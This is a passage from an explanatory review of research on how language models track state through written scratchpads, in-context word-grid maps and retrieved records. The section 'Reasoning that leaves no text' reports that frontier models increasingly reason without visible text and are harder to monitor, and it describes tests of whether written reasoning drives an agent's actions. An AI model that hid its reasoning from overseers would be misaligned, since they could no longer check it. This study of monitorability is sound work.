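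The original puzzles could not expose this shortcut because they never had two objects with the same name. An object removed from one box was gone from the world, so suppressing it everywhere gave the right answer. Tang and colleagues used their account of the tag to predict that three kinds of puzzle would cause errors, and wrote 300 examples of each. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the model wrongly left the object out, and the share of those errors fixed by nullifying the tag at the best single layer.

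| Puzzle | CodeLlama-13B: errors | Fixed | Llama-3.1-70B: errors | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

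The puzzle with two pills is the cleanest test. The instruction about the hat makes no sense as written, and a human reader might also suspect that the writer meant Box 3. CodeLlama-13B made the predicted errors with the peach, but Llama-3.1-70B made only a handful, so it can evidently let a later sentence override the tag. Nullifying the tag also helped CodeLlama-13B least with the peach, as one would expect, because the model still has to work out which of the two sentences came last.

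These results are strong evidence that the model has learned a heuristic about names rather than the rule about boxes. The two give the same answers on the familiar puzzles, so the difference doesn't show up in ordinary scores, but the heuristic fails when two objects share a name.

### Why written steps help

Each layer of a transformer works on the results of the layer below, so a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers is fixed, however many changes a puzzle has, and this limits how many steps a model can carry out in sequence before it answers.

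A model can make its layers go further by grouping the steps. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to track the order of a few objects through a series of rearrangements. They found no sign that the models simulated the rearrangements one by one. One layer combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, a later layer combined the pairs into fours, and so on. If *a*ₜ is the rearrangement at step *t*, then after *l* such rounds the hidden state at that step represents the combined effect of

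*a*₍ₜ₋₂ˡ₊₁₎ … *a*ₜ

which is the last 2ˡ rearrangements. Eight of them take three rounds, and a thousand take about ten. Some of the models also used a shortcut. Every swap of two objects switches the arrangement between an "even" and an "odd" type, so counting whether the number of swaps is even or odd rules out half of the possible answers. Grouping delays the problem but doesn't remove it, because the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list and the number of layers does not.

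Writing removes this limit. Each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so a result that took the whole network to compute can become the starting point for another pass. With *L* layers and *T* written tokens, the longest possible chain of dependent calculations grows from about *L* to about *L* × *T*. According to theoretical work summarised in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025), a transformer can represent any finite automaton if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length.

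Suppose three boxes contain an apple, a bell and a cup, in that order, and the model writes the full state after every swap. The last column shows what should follow if somebody changes the second line.

| Step | Instruction | Boxes 1, 2, 3 as written | Boxes 1, 2, 3 if line 2 is changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap Boxes 1 and 2 | bell, apple, cup | bell, apple, cup |
| 2 | Swap Boxes 2 and 3 | bell, cup, apple | **cup, bell, apple** |
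| 3 | Swap Boxes 1 and 3 | apple, cup, bell | apple, bell, cup |
| 4 | Swap Boxes 1 and 2 | cup, apple, bell | bell, apple, cup |

The model needs only line 3 and the fourth instruction to write line 4. The rule for making a swap is in its weights, and the current arrangement is in the context. Without the written lines, it would have to work out the combined effect of all four swaps before answering. It could not find the bell by looking up its last mention, because the instructions name only boxes.

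This division of labour also makes the task easier to learn. Three objects have six possible orders and there are three possible swaps, so 18 different updates are enough for puzzles of any length, although there are 59,049 different lists of ten swaps. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, prove a general result of this kind for chains of reasoning in which each step depends only on a limited stretch of recent text. Suppose there are |*E*| distinct steps, and training examples are complete chains drawn at random. The average number of examples that it takes to see every step of all but a fraction *ε* of the possible chains is then at most

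|*E*| / *ε*

and |*E*| can be tiny compared with the number of chains.

Ordinary reasoning text partly has this structure too. Nadgir and colleagues let two Qwen3 models read only the question and the most recent part of their own reasoning, which was less than a tenth of the average length of the full reasoning. The models kept at least 90% of their normal accuracy on school mathematics problems, but as little as 65% on a set of hard science questions. In mathematics, the latest lines apparently contain most of the information required for the next step.

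### Inside a network that writes its states

Zhang and colleagues looked inside small transformers that they had trained to write down the state after every move. Their puzzles had 60 possible states and 60 moves, and each state could result from 60 combinations of a previous state and a move. They could match 90% of the neurons in the last layer to particular states. A neuron matched to one state became active mainly for the combinations that lead to that state.

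They then measured whether different histories that end in the same state activate the same neurons. If *N* and *N*′ are the sets of active neurons after the two histories, their score is

|*N* ∩ *N*′| / |*N* ∪ *N*′|

The score was close to 1, and histories that ended in different states activated almost entirely different neurons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network contains the automaton. Vafa and colleagues' taxi test also checks whether a network treats histories that end in the same state alike, but it uses the continuations the network accepts, so the scores aren't comparable.

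The evidence is good for puzzles of the length seen in training. Networks trained on puzzles of up to 20 moves solved 99% of those with 20 moves, 53% with 23 and none with 30. A correct rule for single updates should work at any length, so something else in the process must have failed. For instance, the networks may have had trouble finding the right move in a longer list.

### Changing one written line

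A correct answer at the end of a scratchpad doesn't prove that the model relied on the steps it wrote, because it might have computed the answer internally. We can test this by changing one written state, as in the table above, and checking whether the later steps follow the change. This is a causal intervention on the context, so it doesn't require access to the model's hidden states.

When Zhang and colleagues falsified the most recent state in their networks' scratchpads, accuracy on the next state fell to 1.7%. Falsifying older states barely reduced accuracy. The networks therefore depended on the latest state, but low accuracy alone doesn't show whether they followed the false state or just broke down. After Zhang and colleagues trained a network on scratchpads that contained such errors, its accuracy with a false latest state rose to 89.6%. Their probes suggest that it had learned to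 recover the true state from its earlier hidden states.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, measured directly whether models follow a changed line. Each puzzle had four boxes, with one letter in each, and 2 to 24 swaps. Xin replaced one written state with a different arrangement of the same letters and had the model continue from there. A model that follows the change should give the answer you get by applying the remaining swaps to the false state.

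The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, carried the false state forward in 16–18% of cases, and the largest, with 14 billion, in 97–100%. The rate rose with size from 27% to 98% in Gemma 3 models and from 7% to 73% in Llama 3 models. Some of this increase is mechanical, because a model that makes mistakes with ordinary swaps can't carry a false state forward correctly either. But the increase remained when Xin counted only puzzles where the model's unedited work was correct up to the changed line. One of the smallest Qwen3 models then followed the change 44% of the time, and its largest counterpart more than 99%.

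Xin also had the models answer without writing anything. With four or more swaps, every capable model scored at chance, about 4%. Qwen3-14B, which solved nearly every 24-swap puzzle in writing, could not solve four-swap puzzles without it. The limit on layers can't be the whole explanation, because grouping would handle four swaps in two rounds and these models have dozens of layers. More likely, they never learned a reliable procedure for combining swaps internally during training.

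After a change, no model went back to the correct sequence in more than 6% of cases, although the starting arrangement and all the swaps were still in the context. The models used the written state without checking it. That is hardly a fault in this puzzle, since checking would mean redoing all the previous swaps. But an agent that treats its own notes the same way will carry an old mistake forward.

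Nadgir and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained a small model to solve equations. Versions that wrote out the current equation more often were more accurate. The researchers then inserted random operations, such as adding 5 to both sides, which a careful solver can undo. With an insertion probability of 30% per operation, the version that wrote the equation after every operation gave 190 correct answers, compared with 428 for a version that never wrote it. The version that never wrote the equation was more robust largely because it made little use of its written reasoning. Without insertions, it was no more accurate than a model that wrote no reasoning at all.

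### When the reasoning contains a plan

In a swap puzzle, a model only has to update the state, but an agent also has to decide what to do with it. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) had two Qwen models archive files without touching any that were locked. From time to time, the agent was told only that a file's lock had been switched, and had to work out from the history whether the file was now locked. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with 1.4–2.3% with reasoning. Most of the benefit came from reasoning afresh before each action, and also keeping the earlier reasoning in the context made little difference in short episodes.

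Mouseli and Moayedi then built pairs of histories that were identical except that a file was locked in one and unlocked in the other. After its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B did not move the locked file in any of the 114 pairs. When they replaced that reasoning with its reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. When they changed only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked, the action changed in one pair.

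The written reasoning had a great deal of influence, but the agent was following the plan at least as much as the facts behind it, so somebody who ran only this last test might miss that influence. A separate test on saved histories supports this. Giving Qwen3-8B a correct table of every lock reduced the share of its attempts that were aimed at locked files from 49% to 32%, while its own reasoning reduced it to 6%. Even with the correct state in its context, the agent often failed to act on it. To test whether an agent uses a recorded state, an experimenter also has to change the conclusions drawn from that state or have the agent draw them again.

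### Reasoning that leaves no text

Findings about one model's scratchpad may not hold for another. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Xin's largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Xin had switched off the Qwen3 models' built-in mode for longer reasoning. Even among models up to that size, accuracy on two swaps without writing rose from 9% to 58% as the models got larger. A frontier model may solve much longer puzzles internally. If so, it wouldn't need written steps on some puzzles where a smaller model does. Xin suggests this is why Tamera Lanham and other researchers found in 2023 that larger models often depended less on their written reasoning. Researchers therefore have to measure the scratchpad's role for each model and level of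 difficulty, by comparing answers with and without writing, and before and after changing a written line.

The same kind of intervention is possible when there is no text to change. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes a test on models that perform intermediate steps in hidden vectors instead of words. The researchers took two problems with the same last input but different intermediate results, and copied the hidden state from one into the other. When they did this at the start of the hidden reasoning, the model gave the answer to the problem the state came from in 90.1% of cases. By the fifth hidden step the rate was 0.5%, because the model had already used the intermediate result. An experimenter who changed only that step would wrongly conclude that the model had never used it.

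## A map inferred from a sequence of words: represented but not always used

In the box puzzles, the text names every box and describes every change, but an agent exploring an unfamiliar building has to infer the layout from the order in which it sees the rooms. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave language models a simplified version of this problem. They placed 16 common, unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk over the grid, moving one square up, down, left or right at each step, and listed the words they landed on. The model reads only this list and has to predict the next word. Any word next to the list's last word on the grid is a correct answer.

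The words are placed on the grid at random, so the model's weights can't contain the layout. The context contains it only indirectly, in which words follow which. Any map the model has must be in the hidden states it computes as it reads, and that map disappears with the context.

### How hidden states come to mirror a grid

Park and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged each word's hidden states over its recent appearances and measured whether neighbours on the grid had similar averages. Their measure is the *Dirichlet energy*,

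*E* = Σᵢⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

where *h*ᵢ is the average hidden state of word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 if they are not. The energy is low when neighbours have similar hidden states.

In a hypothetical example, a square has a word at each corner: apple, lamp, orange and coat, in that order around it. The hidden states in this example have two dimensions, though real ones have thousands. Early in the walk, the hidden states still reflect the words' ordinary meanings, so apple (0, 0) is close to orange (0, 1), while lamp (2, 0) and coat (2, 1) are farther away. After a long walk, the hidden states are apple (0, 0), lamp (1, 0), orange (1, 1) and coat (0, 1).

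| Pair | Neighbours on the square? | Squared distance, early | Squared distance, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, lamp | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| lamp, orange | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| orange, coat | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| coat, apple | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| apple, orange | No | 1 | 2 |
| lamp, coat | No | 1 | 2 |

The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the energy falls from 36 to 8. It would also fall if all the hidden states moved closer together, and it would reach zero if they merged into a single point, which would not be a map. Dividing by the same sum over all pairs, neighbours or not, corrects for this. Here the ratio falls from 36/40 = 0.9 to 8/16 = 0.5.

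In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy fell as the walk got longer, and a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states came to look like the grid. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

They also ran a small causal test, editing the last word's hidden state so that its position on the map matched another word's. When they edited three dimensions, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new position 68% of the time, compared with 16% after a random edit.

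### Copying as a rival explanation

A model can name a word's neighbour without a map. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two are neighbours, so the model can answer "bird" the next time it reads "apple". Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model mostly does this. An induction circuit has two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state. Induction heads then use this information to find what followed the current word earlier. Switching off 32 induction heads reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from about 90% to 40%, and switching off 32 previous-token heads reduced it to about 30%. Switching off 32 random heads reduced it only to about 85%.

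The map could be a by-product of this copying. The preceding word in a walk is always a neighbour, so previous-token heads mix each word's hidden state with those of its neighbours. Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector **e**ᵢ and applied one round of mixing,

**ẽ**ᵢ = **e**ᵢ + (average of **e**ⱼ over the neighbours *j* of word *i*)

which was enough to make the grid appear in a plot. In the real model, the grid also remained visible after Arditi switched off the induction heads, although accuracy had collapsed.

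Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, erased three directions in the hidden states that contained most of the visible map. The probability that the model gave to valid neighbours fell from 89% to 70%, while erasing three random directions had no effect. The map therefore contributes to the model's predictions, but the model can do most of the task without those three directions.

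Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, also conclude that copying and a representation of the layout work together. They mixed walks over a grid with walks over a ring and found the two layouts in separate directions of the hidden states. They then added the average difference between hidden states from grid walks and ring walks to the hidden states during new ring walks. This moved the model's predictions almost halfway towards the grid, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. When they replaced a late hidden state from a ring walk with one from a grid walk, the model favoured grid neighbours. That result is weaker evidence for a map, because a late hidden state may already contain the predicted words, however the model arrived at them.

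A model can name a neighbour almost entirely by copying from the walk, so this is a poor test of whether it can use a map. A better test would require an answer that doesn't appear directly in the walk.

### The same question after a short delay

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation *deployable* in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and *inert* if it does not. It is *flexibly deployable* if it plays such a role in contexts other than the one that produced it. By these definitions, a map can be deployable when the model predicts the next step of a walk but inert when somebody asks for directions.

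They tested four open-weight models, OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Gemma 3, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The first test varied only the point at which the model had to answer. In one condition, the model continued a walk that was already part of its own reply. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens separated its last word from the model's prediction.

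The models reliably named a valid neighbour when they could continue the walk at once, but struggled after the short delay. Their hidden states reflected the layout about equally well in both conditions, and longer walks didn't help.

Arditi's account would explain the difference. An induction head looks for earlier appearances of the token the model has just read. If that token is "apple", the head can find "bird" after an earlier "apple", but if it is a formatting token, the head has no useful pair to repeat. Even after a formatting token, a model with a usable map could look up the last word's neighbours, but these models mostly failed to.

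### Two steps down

In Lepori and colleagues' second test, which they call *adaptive world modelling*, the model must apply a rule to the layout. After the walk, the model reads pairs of words that follow an unstated rule, such as "two steps down", and then has to complete a new pair. A walk moves only one square at a time, so the two words of such a pair are never next to each other in the text, and the model can't answer by repeating a pair from the walk.

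On the four-by-four grid, the open-weight models reached about 40% accuracy for rules of one or two steps, only slightly better than simple guessing strategies that are right 33% of the time. For one step down, the strategy is to guess any neighbour seen in the walk. For two steps down, the six example pairs and the new word in the prompt account for 13 of the 16 words, so the strategy is to pick one of the other three at random.

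Lepori and colleagues then added the coordinates of every word to the prompt. Some models now exceeded 75% on the same grid, so difficulty in working out the rule from examples can't fully explain the earlier failure. The hidden states of the words in the walk reflected the grid, but those of the same words in the example pairs reflected it less well. This suggests the problem was that the map had not carried over to the example pairs, where the model needed it.

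They conclude that the models largely did not use the map. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred this from the models' poor answers and the weaker map in the example pairs. They did not erase the map to see whether the answers changed.

A model that reasons in writing can also work out the map in its scratchpad. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash with longer walks. Some did much better than the open-weight models on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Lines are easier partly because a word on a line has at most two words exactly two steps away, while a word on a grid usually has more.

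Both Gemini models answered almost perfectly when the prompt included the coordinates. Without them, the models usually but not always recognised that the walk came from a grid of the right size, even though a reply only had to mention such a grid to pass. They could apply the rule once they had a map, so their main difficulty was building a usable one.

Written reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash often did much better with its reasoning switched off, especially at predicting the next word on lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning could not be switched off completely, often did worse when limited to 128 reasoning tokens. Newer models have overtaken all four, and some do far better on grids.

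### Practice on other grids

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, gave models worked examples before the real problem. Each example had its own walk, pairs that showed the rule, and a final question with its answer. The grid had the same shape as in the real problem but held different words, so the examples could not reveal where any word in the real problem belonged. The rule was always two steps in one direction.

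Adding up to 32 worked examples raised accuracy in nine models from seven families. Examples on grids of other shapes also helped. Lepori and colleagues had also given their models a form of practice, three rounds on a single grid whose words stayed in place, but the models still did poorly.

GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% after 32 worked examples, with reasoning switched off and an output limit that allowed only a short answer. The grid results from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 therefore don't show what current models can do.

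Worked examples could also raise scores without improving how models use the map, because models could learn from them that the answer is always a word the pairs haven't used yet. Matsutani and colleagues tested this by shuffling the words of the final walk, which destroys the information about the layout. The accuracy of three Qwen3 models fell only slightly, so much of their improvement came from eliminating used words. The closed models, including GPT-6.1-Terra, lost much more accuracy. Among answers that were one of the three unused words, worked examples still raised the share of correct ones above the one-third expected from guessing. The models, especially the larger ones, had therefore also learned something about using the layout.

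### An equally good map in a different place

To find out what had changed inside the models, Matsutani and colleagues trained linear probes on the words in the final walk. For words on an ordinary grid, a probe reduces each hidden state *h* to two coordinates *z*, and estimates the probability that words *u* and *v* are neighbours from the distance between them:

*p* = *σ*(*β* − ‖*z*ᵤ − *z*ᵥ‖²)

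where *σ* turns any number into a probability and *β* sets the distance at which the probability is one half. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random pair of neighbours as closer than a random pair of words that are not neighbours. Guessing scores 0.5. On the four-by-four grid, a probe on a middle layer of the smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.78 without worked examples and 0.76 with 16. The Dirichlet energy of these words barely changed either. The worked examples had not made the map any clearer.

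A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of a hidden state's numbers reveals the information. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, it can miss structure that a non-linear probe would recover. If the linear probe's score holds steady, the linearly readable part of the map has stayed about as good, but something else could have improved.

A probe's score can also overstate what the model represents. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), a probe can succeed by memorising individual words, and researchers check for this by training it on random labels. Memorisation is less of a worry here because the words change places from one grid to the next.

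A high score also doesn't establish that the model uses the map. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), for example, probes could often identify a concept's broader category from the hidden states of Qwen3 14B, but editing the directions the probes used only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

Although the map was no clearer, it had moved. The smallest Qwen3 model's hidden states have 2,560 dimensions, and the probe finds the map in a flat, two-dimensional part of this space, called a subspace. Matsutani and colleagues measured the overlap between two such subspaces as

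*S* = tr(*ΠΠ*′) / *r*

where *Π* and *Π*′ are the projections onto the two subspaces and *r* is their dimension. The overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the last layer, the overlap between the map without worked examples and the map with 16 was only 0.19. Between 16 and 32 examples it was 0.88, so the map had nearly settled. The words kept roughly the same positions relative to each other throughout.

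The map's location matters because each part of a network responds only to some directions in the hidden state. If the map moves, it can therefore become available to parts of the network that could not use it before. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that this is why worked examples help, but they did not test the idea by moving the map themselves.

### Erasing the map, and erasing something else

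To test whether the model depends on the map, they subtracted each word's position on it from the word's hidden states. They made this edit at every layer, trained a new probe to find what was left of the map, and repeated the procedure up to 20 times.

Almost any interference with hidden states can make a model worse, and a model may be more fragile without worked examples than with them. The control was therefore to erase a random subspace that was perpendicular to the map and had the same number of dimensions, changing each word's hidden state by the same amount. Only a larger drop in performance than this control causes is evidence that the model relies on the map.

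The first two rows of the table show how much each edit reduced the log-probability of the correct answer for the smallest Qwen3 model on the four-by-four grid. The last row covers three Qwen3 models on five kinds of grid.

| | No worked examples | 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from erasing the map | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Damage from erasing a random subspace | 0.221 | 0.052 |
| Cases in which erasing the map did more damage | 1 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

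Without worked examples, erasing the map did less damage than erasing something random, the control. With 16 examples, it did twice as much damage as the control. In this model and grid, damage from erasing the map fell slightly, while damage from the control fell by three quarters. Damage from the control fell in all 15 cases, and damage from erasing the map rose in eight. The gap between them moved in the predicted direction every time, and the change was statistically significant in 12 cases. So the models came to rely on the map more *relative to other directions* in their hidden states, but erasing it did not always become more harmful.

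The procedure may also underestimate how much the models use the map. After 20 rounds of erasing, a new probe on the last layer of the smallest model still scored about 0.7, so much of the map remained.

These results are fair evidence that added context can change whether a model uses a map without changing how well its hidden states for the words in the walk encode that map. In the pairs that show the rule, where Lepori and colleagues had found a weaker map, worked examples did improve the encoding. With worked examples, the model also attended relatively more to the walk when it answered. The examples therefore seem to help the model transfer a map it already has to the words it must answer about. The weights stayed the same throughout, and the model had to infer each new grid's layout from that grid's walk.

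Besides recording facts about its surroundings, an agent's notes might help it use its observations of one place by showing how to answer questions about another. Matsutani and colleagues found a similar effect on Mind2Web, a test in which a model chooses the next action on a web page. Worked examples from other websites raised the model's success on unfamiliar ones. They did not probe or erase anything in that experiment, so the examples may have improved the model's use of the page's structure, or only taught it what a good answer looks like.

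## The same facts in a model's weights and in a retrieved record

The models in the grid experiments had not been trained on the layouts, so they could find each one only in their context. A written record of an experience can add a great deal even when a model has already trained on that experience, because a model that has learned a fact in one form often can't answer a question about it posed from another direction.

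### Who taught Aristotle?

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and other researchers reported that language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". They called this the reversal curse. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can usually answer "Who did Plato teach?" but not "Who taught Aristotle?" It can answer both questions when the sentence is in its context.

A fair test needs a reversed question that the original sentence answers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the names may not produce one. Plato taught Aristotle, but it doesn't follow that Aristotle taught Plato. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), the failures came mainly from the order in which the training text presented the two names, not from the models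 lacking the concept of an inverse relation. Training on both orders largely removed the failures.

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider failure at latent learning, which means picking up information that is irrelevant to the present task but may be useful for a later one. The term comes from experiments with rats that began in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but ran straight to the right place when they returned hungry or thirsty. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training a network's weights mostly fails to produce latent learning, and that retrieval can fill the gap.

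### Four tasks with ideal retrieval

They trained models from scratch on four tasks, with and without *oracle retrieval*, in which the experimenters choose the records. During training and testing, they gave the models with retrieval at least one past document they knew was relevant, mixed with irrelevant ones in most tasks. They did not train the models to predict the retrieved text.

Each of 4,096 codebooks translated 40 input symbols into code. A training document contained a codebook, a message encoded with it, or both. For some codebooks, the researchers kept certain symbols out of every training message, although the codebook still listed them. The ordinary model could recite these codebooks, and could encode the missing symbols when it had the codebook in its context. Without the codebook in context, it scored close to zero on messages made up of those symbols. The model with retrieval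 did very well on these messages.

**Reversals.** The training data contained 20,000 invented facts, such as one creature being fiercer than another, and the reverse of all but 200 of them. The ordinary model had seen thousands of examples of reversal but still scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. Retrieval again solved most of the problem.

In the test with facts in ordinary prose, the questions required reversals and two-step deductions about 1,100 entities. The ordinary model did fairly well when it could guess from similar entities, for instance that eagles have wings because other birds do. With fewer such hints, both models did worse, and the one with retrieval had a clearer but still modest advantage.

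**Mazes.** An agent moved through mazes, seeing only the five-by-five block of squares around it. Each maze contained 20 objects, and training sent the agent to 15 of them. It often passed the other five but never had to go to them. In one version, the agent learned by trial and error from images of 3,072 mazes. In the other, it learned to imitate optimal routes through 100 mazes drawn in text characters. In both versions, retrieval helped the agent reach the five unpractised objects substantially more often, though still much less often than the practised ones.

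The maze result is the most relevant to agents, but it depended partly on which records the experimenters chose. In the text version, they retrieved only routes through the same maze that included the goal object and began at or near the agent's position. The agent could follow such a route until it saw the object, so its success is weak evidence that it had a map.

### Learning to use a record

Retrieval helped much less if training had not already taught the model to use information from elsewhere in the same document. In the reversal task, one training document in eight contained a fact together with its reverse. When Lampinen and colleagues left these documents out, the model with retrieval got only about 12% of the missing reversals right. A similar change to the codebook task reduced the model's score to about 6%. The trial-and-error maze agent normally pursued five goals in a row in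 the same maze. When it had only one goal per episode, it failed to reach the unpractised objects even with retrieval. These results, like those from the worked examples on other grids, suggest that models may need practice before they can use what is in their context.

Retrieving irrelevant documents did not help, and neither did training on more text at once, so the benefit came from what the records contained.

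Lampinen and colleagues limit their claim to one kind of generalisation. They acknowledge an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on separate statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent's AI, the model could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that associations between the names may have been enough, and note that success rates in such experiments are usually low. They also left out the difficult task of finding the right record among many, which a working agent would have to do. Adding reversed facts to the training data is an alternative to retrieval, but somebody has to guess in advance which questions will come up.

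### Facts that the weights hold but a question does not reach

A model that can't answer a question may have learned the fact only weakly, or it may have learned it well but be unable to retrieve it with that question. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated these explanations by training two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on facts about invented countries and capitals. One copy first saw 1,000 facts only as statements, while the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and dialogues. Both copies then trained identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

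Both copies could complete almost every new statement. But when the prompt was a list entry such as "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the copy trained only on statements got 0% right, while the other got 97.7%. The statement-only copy still scored 0% after training four times as long on the new statements. Practice in other forms helped even when it was about currencies (90.0%) or gave the wrong capitals (63.9%), so the model had learned something about retrieval that did not depend on the facts.

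Jang and colleagues then took the copy that scored 0% and replaced its hidden state just before the answer with the one that the statement form produces. This raised its accuracy on the list form to 96.3%. The weights therefore already contained the capitals, but the list form did not put the model into a state from which it could retrieve them. Adding a single fixed direction to the hidden state instead raised accuracy to 92.1%, and a direction derived from birth years worked nearly as well for capitals.

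A wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the model's weights. If a retrieved record corrects the answer, the record may have supplied a fact the weights lack, or one they contain but the model couldn't recall.

### Learning to ask instead of learning the answer

Training with a tool can also change what the weights learn. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares models that memorised a database with models that learned to query it (*in-tool learning*).

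Memorising is expensive because a model's weights can hold only so much information. Suppose a database has |*N*| people, and attribute *a* can take |*V*ₐ| different values. If the model has *P* parameters (another word for its weights) that store *b* bits each, it can memorise every possible database of this size only if

*bP* ≥ |*N*| Σₐ log₂ |*V*ₐ|

The left side is the number of bits in the weights, and the right side is the number needed to specify the database. In the experiments, each person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, or about 31 bits per person. Other studies suggest that language models store about 2 bits per parameter in practice, so each person's facts would take up about 16 parameters, or 4 per fact. Houliston and colleagues measured roughly 8 parameters per fact.

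A model with a query tool only has to recognise which attribute the question is about, copy the name into a query, and copy the result into its answer. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight blocks can do this for a database of any number of people. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them.

They therefore trained small transformers, with up to 600,000 parameters, and looked for the smallest that could recall at least 95% of the facts. The required size kept growing with the database when models lacked the tool, but levelled off at around 1,000 facts when they had it. Models trained on fewer facts than that did worse on new databases than a model that always gives the same answer, which suggests they had memorised particular entries. Models trained on more facts could query databases they had never seen, so they had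 learned a general querying skill rather than memorised the facts.

With the tool, the model also has much less need to learn the facts, because each value is already in its context when it writes the answer, and it can copy the value from there. According to *KARLA* (2026), other researchers have deliberately left retrieved values out of what a model trains to predict so that it learns to look them up. The levelling-off in model size is indirect evidence that the same thing happened here. A more direct test would be to disconnect the database and see how many of the facts the model can still produce.

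Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on up to 50,000 facts. Memorising the facts made the models worse at choosing plausible sentence endings, a rough test of general language ability, and the smaller models got worse by the most. Learning to use the tool took fewer than 20 training steps and barely affected this ability.

The capacity argument for retrieval is strongest when facts are arbitrary. When Houliston and colleagues made members of a family share a birthplace, address and occupation, models needed fewer parameters to memorise the data. Similarly, the rules of a game can be much shorter than a list of everything that happens in it. An agent may therefore have good reason to look up where things are in a building, but less reason to look up how doors work.

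### Training a note back into the weights

Developers can also move information in the other direction, from the context into the weights. In *self-distillation from context*, the same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher has a fact in its prompt and the student does not. At each position in an answer, training brings the student's probabilities *S* for the next token closer to the teacher's probabilities *T*, by reducing

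KL(*T* ‖ *S*) = Σᵥ *T*(*v*) log [*T*(*v*) / *S*(*v*)]

where *v* ranges over all possible tokens. If this reaches zero, the student answers the training prompts without the note just as the teacher does with it.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) compared this with ordinary fine-tuning. They trained 20 invented facts into Qwen3-4B one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The test questions asked the model both to state the fact and to use it, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the relevant fact.

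After fine-tuning on one fact in two fixed formats, lenient scores were 26–28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the model could often recite a fact it couldn't use. Fine-tuning on 24 varied examples reduced the gap to 3–4 points. Some of those examples drew out the fact's consequences, but varied prompts that only asked the model to recall or rephrase the fact also reduced the gap, from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

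The difference was larger after all 20 facts. The table gives strict accuracy on questions about the first 19, excluding those that contrasted the fact with common knowledge.

| How the researchers trained in each fact | Accuracy on earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on repeated statements | 1% |
| Self-distillation on answers written by the teacher | 13% |
| Self-distillation on the student's own answers, reducing KL(*T* ‖ *S*) | 27% |
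| Self-distillation on the student's own answers, reducing KL(*S* ‖ *T*) | 31% |
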